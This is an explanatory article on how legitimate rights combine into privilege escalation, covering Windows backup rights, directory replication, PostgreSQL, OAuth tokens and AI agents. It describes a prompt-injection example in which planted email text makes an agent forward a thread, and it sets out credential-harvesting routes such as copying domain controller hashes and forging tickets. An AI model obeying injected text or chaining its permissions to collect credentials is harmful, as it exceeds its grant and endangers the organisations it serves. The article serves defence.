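# How Legitimate Permissions Combine into Privilege Escalation: Bulk Data Access, Credentials and AI Agents

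## What are permissions, privileges and credentials, and how can rights combine?

Privilege escalation means gaining more authority in a computer system than the people who run it intended. In its best-known form, an intruder exploits a faulty program. In another form, every program works as designed. An administrator gives someone a right that their job requires, such as the right to copy every file to a backup, and later gives them a second right that the job also requires. Together, the two rights give access to something that neither does alone, often a store of passwords or keys, which can then be used to reach much more. Engineers were writing about versions of this problem in the 1970s. It now also arises when companies give such rights to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out the actions.

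### The basic terms

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a nurse's account at a clinic or the program that prints the clinic's appointment letters. A *permission* is a grant that lets a principal perform an operation on a resource. For example, the nurse may be allowed to read the charts of her own ward but not change them. An *access control list* belongs to a resource and names the principals that may use it. The sharing panel of an online document, for instance, might show that three colleagues can edit the document and the rest of the department can only read it.

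A *system-wide privilege* attaches to the principal rather than to individual files, and it applies across the whole machine regardless of the access lists on those files. It works like a caretaker's master key, which opens every door in the building even though none of them has the caretaker's name on it. The Windows right to back up files is one example.

Similar rights exist over business data. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of the 1975 tutorial, describes an airline whose reservation agents may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agents, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both employees can see some of the same bookings, but the reservation agent has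 to know each passenger's name, while the boarding agent can get the whole list at once. The boarding agent holds a *bulk-access right*, a right to read a whole class of data without the usual check on each item.

A *credential* is a secret that proves identity or authority, such as the PIN a customer types at a cash machine. Other examples are passwords, cryptographic keys, the tokens programs present to each other, and password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords.

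An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through *tools*, which are functions or services it can call. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The tools it calls are a mail search, a retrieval function and a function that writes files. Each requires a permission, such as permission to read that user's mailbox.

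*Prompt injection* is text in data an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of an email thread, and a line that an attacker has planted in one of the emails causes the agent to forward the thread to all the user's contacts. The attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, not access to the conversation between user and agent. A flat ban on outside instructions would not work because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a tool's documentation is also outside text, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool.

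### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The best-known rule for granting rights, the principle of *least privilege*, comes from the same 1975 tutorial. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder offered least privilege as one of eight design principles, none of which they treated as absolute. They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to look more closely.

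Of the reasons for least privilege, the one about interactions comes closest to addressing the problem of combined rights, but it does so only in part. Least privilege compares a set of rights with what a job requires, not with what those rights allow in combination. A technician may hold only the rights her work requires and still be able to combine them to obtain every password in the company. Applying the principle strictly will remove many dangerous combinations because it leaves fewer rights to combine, but it cannot remove a combination if the job requires every right in it.

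A second classic idea explains how a program that holds rights from two parties can misuse them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' source code into something the machine could run, was in a system directory. Hardy's colleagues wanted it to collect statistics on which language features people used, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

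Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. Such a program is called a *confused deputy* when one party's input leads it to use authority that it holds for someone else's purposes. Hardy found it surprisingly hard to say who was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

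Tymshare tried to fix the problem by letting a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. By then, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy proposed using *capabilities* instead. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Hardy was by then an architect at a firm that had built a capability system, so he was not a neutral judge of this solution, but his account of the problem does not depend on it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later confirmed in a formal model that access control and capability systems differ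 fundamentally, and gave what they describe as the first formal characterization of freedom from such attacks.

### Composed privilege escalation and its relatives

*Composed privilege escalation* is the gaining of authority that nobody meant to grant, through a combination of rights each of which somebody granted legitimately.

Suppose a support engineer is allowed to read an archive of old configuration files, which she uses to rebuild failed servers. She is also allowed to connect to the payroll server, because she checks every morning that it responds. Without a payroll password, she can do nothing more there. But one of the archived files contains the password that the payroll program uses to sign in. With it, she can sign in as that program and open the payroll. She could not do this if she lacked either right. Each right was granted for a good reason, but nobody decided that she should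 see what her colleagues earn.

She could have reached the same salary data in other ways, which would need different fixes. If an error in the payroll software had let her skip the password check, the vendor could patch it. In the composed case there may be nothing to patch, since every check works as its designers intended. If an administrator had put her on the payroll's access list by mistake, a reviewer could spot the excessive grant by reading a single line. A payroll clerk who looks up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity is misusing a single right that the company meant to grant.

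MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that makes similar distinctions. In *CWE-269*, the general entry on badly managed privileges, MITRE warns that "privilege escalation" names an impact rather than a cause, and that whoever reports one should look for the mistake behind it. More specific entries cover programs that run with unnecessary privileges, privileges assigned to the wrong party, and what MITRE calls privilege chaining. *CWE-268*, which dates from 2006, defines chaining as two distinct rights combining to allow unsafe actions that neither would allow alone. Privilege chaining is the nearest thing to a standard name for composed escalation, although a composed route can involve more than two rights. The first mitigation MITRE lists is separation of privilege, which means requiring more than one condition before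 access, as with the two keys of a safe-deposit box.

The confused deputy is closer to composed escalation than any of these. At Tymshare, the user had a legitimate right to name an output file and the compiler had a legitimate licence, and together these made it possible to overwrite the billing records. The case fits the definition if one counts rights across principals. But composed escalation doesn't require a deputy, since the support engineer holds both rights herself and can use them knowingly. Rights can also combine across two willing parties. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes collusion between two Android apps, one that can read mail credentials and another that can reach the internet. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. Neither app could have done this alone.

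Some rights are broad enough to cause escalation on their own. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* poses the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking the file's access list for O'Hara is not enough to answer it. He may be absent from the list but have the right to edit it, which alone lets him add himself, or he may have the right to decide who edits it, and so on up. MITRE's *CWE-267* covers rights that permit unsafe actions nobody intended, even when the correct person holds them. Its examples include lesser administrators who can add themselves to the top administrators' group. By the definition above, this is not composed escalation, because the smallest set of rights that reaches the outcome has only one member. There is no combination to break up, so the remedy is to narrow the right or guard it as closely as the full power it gives.

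That test depends, however, on what counts as a right. In MITRE's example of chaining, a help-desk operator may reset users' passwords, and the program never checks whose password is being reset. The operator resets an administrator's password and takes over the account. This takes one unusual right, to reset passwords, and one that everybody has, to sign in with a valid password. MITRE acknowledges some overlap between its two entries. It seems best to count the universal right, because the takeover does not work without it, and so to call the case composed. This changes little for anyone who approves access. Nobody can withdraw the right to sign in, so a right that is dangerous only in combination with one everyone already holds deserves the same caution as a right that is dangerous alone.

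### Other names in recent work

Papers on AI agents use several similar terms, not all with the same meaning. The closest to composed escalation is "semantic privilege escalation", which Chu defines as a sequence of individually authorized tool calls whose compound effect exceeds the intended scope of authorization. It involves no software flaw, and access control that checks one call at a time will miss it. The two concepts overlap heavily, but Chu's is defined by actions rather than by rights, as the older one is. A long series of calls under one permission could therefore qualify. So could an agent reading a confidential file and emailing it to a stranger, even though this leak gives the agent no new authority. A reviewer can look for composed escalation in the grants themselves before anyone has acted, but semantic escalation exists only once there is a sequence of calls to examine.

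Ji and colleagues use plain "privilege escalation" much more broadly, for any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. A single unnecessary tool call counts, even if no rights are combined. They concede that the minimal set of actions is often unknown in advance. Results under this definition may be valuable, but they do not measure how often rights combine.

Two other terms describe text gaining a higher rank without any change in access rights. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) defines "instruction privilege escalation" as content from a tool later reaching the model as though the user or the system's operator had written it, and adds that this need not lead to any action or harm. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) uses "context privilege escalation" to describe malicious content moving from a less privileged source in the agent's context to a more privileged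 one. Either could start an attack in which the agent misuses its permissions.

Practitioners use the term "toxic combination" without a settled definition. In reviews of business software, it usually means permissions that one person should not hold together, such as creating a supplier and approving payments to it, because that person could commit fraud using only powers the company granted. In cloud security, the term often also covers a permission combined with an unpatched flaw or a machine open to the internet. Many toxic combinations are therefore not composed escalations, though some are.

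### Why credentials matter most

Someone who reads a credential can act as another principal, whereas someone who reads a salary list only learns what people earn. To explain how systems check identity, *Basic Principles of Information Protection* uses the analogy of a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The guard knows nothing else about the visitor, so anyone with a copy of the secret gets the same access as its rightful holder. If that access includes changing records or approving payments, a read-only permission has become the power to do both.

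The damage is also hard to detect and undo. Because actions are attributed to principals, the logs record whatever the borrower does under the owner's name. The copied credential keeps working until it is changed or expires, even if the borrower loses the original read permission. The owner's permissions may also expose further credentials, so the first credential can lead to a series of others.

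Scrambling stored passwords gives only limited protection. The method, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Roger Needham, stores each password only after a transformation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse. But *Basic Principles of Information Protection* notes that an attacker needs to reverse the transformation only for the one stored password in hand, and people choose bad passwords. In a study of some 300 self-chosen passwords, more than half were either short enough to guess by trying every possibility or derived from the owner's name, telephone number or something else closely associated with the owner. Keys and tokens often lack even this protection, because a program that has to present a key to another system usually needs it in usable form, and anyone who copies it in that form can use it immediately.

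## Why can a right to back up files give access to every password?

A backup program has to copy files that the people running it have no reason to read. Suppose the access list on a hospital's personnel folder names only two managers. If the nightly backup skipped the folder because the backup account isn't on the list, a disk failure would destroy the records. Administrators could add the account to every access list on the machine, but they would have to do the same for each new folder, and anyone in charge of a folder could remove the account from its list. Windows instead has a system-wide privilege, "Back up files and directories", which an administrator grants once. Chaslin explains in *Beyond ACLs* (2026) that the privilege exists so that backup software can work regardless of the permissions on individual files. It therefore also opens the files where the system keeps its passwords.

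### What the backup right allows

Microsoft's *Back up files and directories* compares the right to holding five permissions on every file and folder, which let the holder pass through folders and run files, list folders and read data, read two kinds of file attributes, and read the access lists themselves. The right also covers the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings and some of its secrets. According to Microsoft's *Privilege Constants (Authorization)*, Windows lets the holder read any file regardless of its access list, but still checks the list for any other kind of access. A holder can therefore copy the personnel records but not change them. Adding an entry to the list that denies backup staff access would not help, because a user right generally overrides a conflicting permission, according to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a guide to privileged accounts.

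The right takes effect only when a program asks for a file through the Windows backup interface, a set of functions meant for backup tools. Otherwise the ordinary permissions apply. A technician who double-clicks the payroll spreadsheet gets an error message, but the backup program she runs can copy the same spreadsheet. This requirement prevents accidental use, but it does not limit what she does with the copy. *Appendix B* describes backup staff as able to override security restrictions "for the sole purpose of backing up or restoring files", but Windows cannot enforce that purpose. Microsoft concedes in its advice on the right that nobody can be sure whether a holder is backing up data or stealing it, and recommends granting the right only to trusted users.

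On workstations and ordinary servers, Administrators and a built-in group called Backup Operators have the right by default. More groups have it by default on *domain controllers*, the servers that check sign-ins across an organisation's Windows network and store Active Directory, the shared directory of the network's accounts and groups. The table combines the defaults for domain controllers from Microsoft's pages on the backup right, *Restore files and directories* and *Allow log on locally*.

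| Group | Back up any file | Restore any file | Log on at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup Operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server Operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account Operators | No | No | Yes |
| Print Operators | No | No | Yes |
| Enterprise Domain Controllers (the controllers' own accounts) | No | No | Yes |

### How the rights combine on a domain controller

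Organisations have to back up their domain controllers, because without the directory nobody can sign in. The directory database on a controller's disk has an entry for every account in the domain, including a hash of its password. Windows encrypts these hashes, but the controller needs them whenever someone signs in, so the key material for decrypting them is in the same machine's registry. According to Semperis, a company that sells Active Directory security services, someone who copies both the database and the key material can use a computer outside the organisation's network to extract the password hashes of the domain's users, the keys used by Kerberos (the main Windows sign-in system) and secrets belonging to privileged service accounts.

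Most of these permissions and files are of little use alone. A print operator can log on to the domain controller, but the database's access list doesn't allow him to read it. Chaslin explains that Windows checks logon rights before it creates a session, so someone with the backup right but no right to log on can't reach the database either. A stolen database reveals names and group memberships, but its password hashes stay encrypted without the key material, which contains none of the domain's accounts.

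The backup right covers both the database and the registry, however, so the combination needs only two grants: the backup right and a way to log on to the controller. Backup Operators has both by default. An administrator who adds a technician to the group may think of it as one modest grant, but it supplies the whole combination. Removing the group's right to log on at the machine still leaves other ways in, because *Appendix B* lists the right to log on for scheduled jobs among the group's direct rights and access over the network among its inherited ones. An administrator also cannot easily limit the grant to one controller, because domain controllers share a policy. Microsoft warns that an account allowed to log on locally to one of them can log on to them all.

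The copied data contains hashes rather than readable passwords, but a hash is often enough to sign in. NTLM, an older Windows sign-in protocol, checks a response computed from the hash, so someone who has the hash can sign in without learning the password. If a system requires the password itself, they can test as many guesses as they like against the hash on their own computer without locking the account.

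One of the accounts in the database is Krbtgt, which no person uses. Domain controllers use its key to protect Kerberos tickets, which show that a controller has already checked a user's identity. Someone with this key can forge tickets for any user, including the most powerful administrator, and the controllers will accept them as tickets they issued. Changing that administrator's password does not prevent this, so the organisation has to replace Krbtgt's key as well.

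### A second route through directory replication

Someone can obtain the same password data without copying any files from the controller. Most organisations run several domain controllers, and a password changed on one must be updated on the others. The controllers request recent changes from each other, a process called replication. Active Directory controls these requests through rights over the domain as a whole. Microsoft's *Extended Rights Reference* describes Replicating Directory Changes as the right needed to replicate changes from a given part of the directory. Microsoft's *DS-Replication-Get-Changes-All* defines a separate right, Replicating Directory Changes All, which allows the replication of "secret domain data".

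Neither right exposes password data alone. An account with only Replicating Directory Changes cannot pull password-like attributes, such as the stored passwords of local administrators and the recovery passwords for encrypted disks, according to the security consultancy Secure Ideas (2022). The "All" right extends replication to secret data, but an account cannot request changes without the plain right. SpecterOps' *GetChangesAll*, part of the documentation for a product that graphs permissions to show possible attack routes, states that the "All" right can be abused only in combination with the plain one.

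An account with both rights can ask a domain controller for other accounts' password hashes, including Krbtgt's. Dill, who leads an attack-simulation team at the security firm SecureLayer7, notes that the account can do this without running any program on the controller, and that the request looks like normal traffic between controllers. There is no flaw to patch, as in the example of the support engineer and the payroll.

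Dill calls the "All" right "the dangerous one", which seems at odds with SpecterOps' description but is reasonable as practical advice. Delegating the plain right is ordinary, and Microsoft publishes instructions for granting it to an account the administrator chooses. An account that already has it needs only the "All" right to complete the pair. An account might receive the plain right directly for one project and the "All" right years later by joining a group, so a reviewer has to consider all of the account's rights together.

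Some accounts need both rights. Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, says the main administrator groups and the system's own account legitimately hold them by default. It also lists the service account for Microsoft Entra Connect, which copies password hashes to Microsoft's cloud directory so that employees can use the same password in both places. Some password-auditing products also have accounts with both rights. Tenable advises checking those accounts with the people responsible and removing the rights from every account without a legitimate need. The Entra Connect account still needs them to read password hashes, so the server that runs it can expose as much as a domain controller and needs the same protection.

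Closing one of the two routes leaves the other open. Semperis points out that security teams often watch for unusual replication requests, which copying the database does not produce.

### Rights to restore files and to bypass read checks on Linux

Restoring files requires a separate right. A restore program has to restore each file's original owner and write into folders it normally couldn't write to. The Windows right "Restore files and directories" gives its holder full write access to any file, regardless of the file's access list, and lets the holder set any valid user or group as the file's owner. Microsoft warns that people with this right can overwrite registry settings, hide data and gain ownership of system objects.

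The restore right, which lets its holder write files, is arguably more dangerous than the backup right. Someone who misuses the backup right still has to find a credential and use it. The restore right can give control of the machine without any credential, because Windows runs many programs with full system authority, and whoever can replace one of them can decide what it does. It can also give access to a file's contents. Microsoft says the restore right includes permission to change a file's access list, so a holder could add themselves to the list and then open the file normally.

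Windows protects some files from the restore right. *Why can't I restore files even when I have backup/restore privileges enabled?*, a discussion on Microsoft's website, reproduces a Windows 10 audit record in which the system refused to let a program write to a file even though the program was using both the backup and restore rights. The file carried a "process trust label", an additional mark that these rights do not override. Files without such a label don't get this protection.

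Linux has a close counterpart to the backup right. On traditional Unix systems, a program running as the superuser, root, bypasses every permission check, while other programs are subject to all of them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which are unrelated to the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed. According to the manual page *capabilities(7)*, the division is meant to limit the damage an attacker can do by taking over a program that has a few capabilities instead of full root power. The capability CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a program skip the checks on reading files and on reading and searching directories. Another, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, lets it skip those checks and the ones on writing and running files. A backup program with only CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH can copy all files without gaining the power to overwrite them.

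On Linux, the read capability is enough to copy credentials. A typical server keeps its password hashes in a file that ordinary users cannot read, but without the extra layer of encryption that a domain controller uses. Its disk may also hold private keys that open other servers. A single server's password file normally covers only that server's accounts, whereas a domain controller's database covers the whole organisation.

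Linux can also attach a capability to a program file, so a process gains the capability by running that program. Administrators can therefore give the right to the backup program without giving it to the people who operate it. But if an operator can choose which files the program copies and where it puts them, the program becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

### Whether logon rules and elevated sessions contain the risk

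A Windows administrator might object that these rights are less useful to an intruder than they appear. The holder first has to log on to the right machine, and many organisations allow few people to log on to a domain controller. Even then, the holder's session may lack the backup right. O'Reilly's *How Token Filtering Works* describes how Windows gives users with certain privileges or group memberships two *tokens* (records of what a session may do), one complete and one without the sensitive privileges. Under a feature called User Account Control, programs start with the reduced token unless the user approves a prompt to run them with full authority. *Use The Privilege* (Stevens, 2015) describes this for the backup right, which is missing from an administrator's ordinary session until they elevate it.

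Logon rules can stop an account from using its privileges, because Windows rejects an account that has no right to log on before there is a session in which to use them. A rule that denies logon also overrides one that allows it, so an administrator can shut out a group whatever other grants its members have. But the default settings let Backup Operators log on to every domain controller, so an organisation that keeps them cannot rely on logon rules for this protection. Microsoft recommends allowing only Administrators to log on there. Tenable's *Ensure 'Allow log on locally' is set to 'Administrators, ENTERPRISE DOMAIN CONTROLLERS'*, which reproduces a widely used security benchmark, recommends allowing only the two groups in its title, plus Backup Operators if the organisation requires it. Following this advice makes the combination harder to use.

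Elevated sessions offer much less protection. User Account Control prompts the user to approve a program, and a user who intends to misuse the backup right will approve it. The feature is useful against software that tries to use an administrator's authority unnoticed, but even there, Chaslin says it has many bypasses. The Windows Club, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft classes it as a "defense-in-depth" feature, meaning one that contains a threat without fully stopping it.

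The prompt also does not always appear. Microsoft's *Description of User Account Control and remote restrictions in Windows Vista* states that when a domain account in the Administrators group logs on to another computer remotely, it gets a full token and User Account Control does not apply. This describes an old version of Windows, and administrators rather than backup staff, so it shows only that accounts do not always get a reduced token. A more basic problem is that backup jobs usually run at night under a service account, when nobody is there to approve a prompt, so the account must be able to use its privilege without one. An intruder who takes over that account gains the same ability.

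Contrary to the objection, an intruder can also find credentials without first reaching a domain controller. According to Semperis, a backup account can read application folders and registry data on any other server where it can log on, and these often contain service passwords, database connection details, access tokens and private keys. One of these credentials may belong to an account with access to the controller.

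### Protecting backup accounts and backup copies

The most useful change is to treat anyone who holds these rights as a top-tier administrator, whatever their job title. Semperis puts such accounts in "Tier 0", the usual name for the accounts and machines that can take control of the whole directory. Semperis sells services in this area, so it benefits if the risk looks serious, but Microsoft reaches much the same conclusion. Microsoft says backup operators cannot change server settings or the membership of administrative groups, but still considers them service administrators, the people responsible for the directory itself, because they can replace files on domain controllers. It also advises against letting anyone below that level manage the membership of the backup operators' group.

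Microsoft ships the Backup Operators group empty, and Semperis recommends keeping it that way. Drawing on its incident response work, Semperis says the group gains members when a software supplier states that its product requires membership, someone adds the account, and nobody reviews the decision later. It gives no figures for how often this happens. If an organisation cannot avoid having members, Semperis recommends barring them from logging on to domain controllers unless there is no workable alternative, restricting them to particular backup servers, and investigating if a person signs in with an account meant for scheduled jobs. It also suggests using service accounts whose passwords Windows manages automatically.

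Official advice differs on who should hold the backup right. Microsoft recommends limiting it to staff who make backups as part of their daily work or, if the backup software runs under its own service account, to that account alone. The United States military's configuration rules are stricter. The version for Windows Server 2022 reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026) requires reviewers to report any account or group other than Administrators that holds the right, with separate provision for applications. The provision matters because an organisation that moved its backup service into the Administrators group to satisfy the rule would give the service far more power than it had before. A service account with only the backup right is safer than a full administrator account if the organisation protects both equally well.

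An organisation can also separate backup from restore duties. The Backup Operators group has both rights, but Windows lets administrators assign them separately. They can give the backup right to the account that runs nightly backups and the restore right to another account reserved for recovery after a failure. Someone who takes over the nightly account then cannot replace system files.

Separating the backup and restore rights does not protect the passwords, because anyone with the backup right can still read them. The restore account also remains dangerous, because its holder can replace programs and change access lists. But the separation keeps the more destructive right out of use on most days. It can cause problems in an emergency, when staff need the restore account quickly, so the organisation has to test the arrangement beforehand. Microsoft warns that changing who holds the backup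 right can interrupt legitimate work, and advises checking that authorised staff can still make backups.

Logging is of limited help. Windows can record every file that someone backs up or restores, but Microsoft advises leaving this setting off because it can generate so many events that they slow the server and fill the log with unimportant entries.

The backup copies need as much protection as the accounts. Microsoft describes someone taking backup media to a non-domain computer on which they are an administrator, restoring the data, taking ownership of the files and reading whatever is unencrypted. The original server's access lists do not prevent this, because an administrator of the second computer can override them. This is another combination of legitimate rights, and it is common because many technicians are administrators of at least one computer, even if it is only their own laptop.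 A full backup of a domain controller contains both the directory database and the key material for its hashes. Anyone who can read the backup storage can therefore obtain the domain's password data without holding any right on the controller, and will not appear in a review of Backup Operators.

Encrypting the backups prevents this only if the backup account cannot also read the key. The controller's own hashes are already encrypted, but the right to back up files gives access to both the hashes and their key. The same problem arises if an organisation keeps its backup key inside the backup or on a server that the backup account can read. Storage administrators should not be able to obtain the key, but the organisation has to be able to retrieve it when every server is down. Old backups need the same protection for as long as the organisation keeps them, because they still contain accounts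 since deleted from the directory, and a hash in them still works if its owner has not changed the password.

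## How does bulk access to business data expose credentials?

Credentials in business data are scattered among support tickets, chat messages, emails, source code and customer records, most of which contain nothing secret. This makes them harder to guard than the passwords on a Windows domain controller, which are in known places. An employee who opens a few records a day may never come across a credential, but someone who can copy every record will probably obtain at least one, even if the company granted that access only for a monthly report.

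### Why business records contain credentials

Many credentials get into business records because somebody needed help. A customer whose program cannot connect to a service sends the support team the failing request, which includes the key. Cloudflare (2025), an American internet infrastructure company, says it does not ask for credentials in support cases, but customers may still paste in keys or logs while troubleshooting. During an outage, an engineer may send a colleague the database password by chat or email because that is the quickest way to restore service. Developers write keys into source code to make a program work and plan to remove them later. Even if they do, the repository usually keeps the earlier version.

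Database rows often contain credentials by design. A program that fetches data from other companies' systems on its customers' behalf has to keep a token for each connection, usually in its own database.

*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 developers, testers and managers about secrets in issue reports, the bug reports and requests that people file with software projects. Of the 45 reasons collected for these leaks, 20 concerned a lack of awareness and 11 urgency. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks, so the proportions are only a rough guide. None of the 50 used an automated tool to look for secrets in issue reports.

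GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the best recent measurement. In 2025, the company found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the difference to developers being less careful when they think nobody outside will see the code. GitGuardian sells software that scans for secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but it also has access to company systems that outside researchers cannot see.

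In 28% of that year's incidents, the secret appeared only in chat, ticket and wiki tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. The company suggests that people share secrets in these tools during urgent troubleshooting, whereas reviews catch many critical leaks in code.

These figures do not measure how likely any one ticket or message is to contain a credential. The closest figure is for public code, where GitGuardian found an exposed credential in about 1.5% of the 1.94 billion commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025. Many exposed credentials no longer work. On code servers that companies had accidentally left open to the internet, 12% of the credentials GitGuardian found were still valid.

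### Four rights that reach whole classes of data

The simplest bulk-access right is an application-wide export. A helpdesk might show each support agent only the cases assigned to them, while a manager can download all cases as a file for analysis. The export skips the check on whether the person has a reason to open a particular case. This becomes dangerous when the exported cases contain credentials and the holder can sign in to the systems they open. The export right is usually enough if the system is a service on the public internet, because anyone with the credential can sign in. To use a credential for an internal database, the holder also needs network access, which the company can withhold.

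Databases have a similar right. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a table can have rules that decide which rows each user sees. For example, a rule might let account managers read only their own customers' records. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates the rule for each row, but skips it for superusers and any role with the BYPASSRLS attribute. A separate role, pg_read_all_data, lets its holder read every table, but PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* specifies that this role does not skip the row rules.

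By default, a table has no row rules, and pg_read_all_data is enough to read all of it. If a table does have row rules, a user needs both grants to be sure of reading every row, because pg_read_all_data shows only the rows that the rules allow and BYPASSRLS doesn't include permission to read the table.

Administrators have a good reason to combine the two. PostgreSQL's developers point out that a backup that silently left out some rows could be disastrous. PostgreSQL's standard backup program therefore sets the database to report an error if a row rule would filter the results, according to PostgreSQLCO.NF, a reference site for the database's settings. If a backup fails with this error, an administrator can fix it by giving the backup account BYPASSRLS, which serves the same purpose as the Windows backup right.

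A table's owner also normally bypasses its row rules, unless the owner opts in to them. If a web application signs in to the database as the owner of its tables, the rules restrict neither the application nor an AI agent connected through the same account. Another predefined role, pg_read_server_files, lets its holder read any file on the server that the database program can read, bypassing the database's permission checks. The developers warn that someone could use it to gain superuser-level access, so it needs as much protection as a superuser account.

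Cloud providers let customers take a snapshot, a copy of an entire disk or database at one moment. As with backup media restored on another computer, the original access lists and any database row rules do not protect the copy. The right to take snapshots is therefore dangerous when combined with the right to restore them elsewhere or share them with another account. If the snapshot is encrypted, reading it also requires permission to use the key.

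A disk snapshot copies configuration files along with business records, and these files often contain the credentials that programs use to reach each other. Container images, which package a program with the files it needs, can also carry its configuration to places where its original access rules do not apply. As a rough indication of the risk from snapshots, GitGuardian found secrets in 18% of the container images it scanned on registries left open to the internet, and 15% of those secrets still worked.

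OAuth is a standard that lets one application use data in another without knowing the user's password. An administrator approves the connection once, and the application receives a token. The token's *scopes* list what it allows, such as reading one calendar or every customer record. Anyone who later presents the token skips the password and second-factor checks required at sign-in.

A scope that covers all records is much more dangerous when combined with the right to renew access while no user is present. OAuth provides this right through a refresh token, which lasts longer than the access token. Someone who steals both tokens can export the data weeks later. Short-lived tokens without renewal would reduce this risk, but many integrations need to run unattended.

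### How much difference a volume limit makes

A company might allow these rights but limit how many records each person can read. Suppose each support ticket independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a working credential. The chance that *n* tickets all contain none is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one credential in *n* tickets is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The table gives this probability for several volumes. The last column uses a higher rate, which combines GitGuardian's 1.5% figure for public commits with the 12% of secrets that still worked on exposed company servers. Those figures come from different places and neither describes tickets, so the column only shows how much the probability depends on the rate.

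| Records read | At least one credential, if 1 record in 10,000 has one | At least one credential, if 18 in 10,000 have one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

At the lower rate, someone who reads 100 tickets will probably find no credentials, while someone who exports 50,000 can expect to find about five. A limit has to be low to help, because halving an export from 100,000 tickets to 50,000 still leaves a chance above 99% of finding a credential. The limit also has to apply to the total over time. Someone who reads 100 tickets every day will have read 36,500 after a year, with a 97.4% chance of having seen at least one credential. A company that does not know how common credentials are in its tickets cannot tell whether a limit of 1,000 is low enough.

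Credentials cluster in real data, so records are not independent. If a customer's key is in the first message of a conversation, every reply may quote it. Suppose each conversation has ten records and any credential in it appears in all ten, while the average stays at one record in 10,000. An export of 50,000 records then covers 5,000 conversations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a credential. The chance that the export contains a credential falls from 99.3% to about 39%, but any credential it does contain appears ten times.

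GitGuardian found that secrets were strongly clustered in data that malicious software had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build servers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100. An average rate can therefore overstate the risk in most collections and greatly understate it in a few.

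Someone who can search the records can choose which 100 to read, which makes them more likely to find a credential. Ahmed and colleagues built their dataset by searching public issue reports for words such as "token" or "secret", then keeping strings that fitted known patterns for credentials. Reviewers judged 5,881 of the 54,148 strings, or about 11%, to be real secrets, but did not test whether any still worked. At that rate, a random sample of 100 of these strings would almost certainly contain a real secret. A limit on exports gives little protection if the same person can search the full text of every ticket.

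### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

In August 2025, intruders exported customer records from many companies and searched them for credentials. They got in through Drift, a website chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, the cloud service where they kept customer records and support cases. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications.

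*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the intruders used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems. The data included support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. The intruders then searched it for Amazon cloud access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google's researchers concluded that the intruders mainly wanted to collect credentials. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

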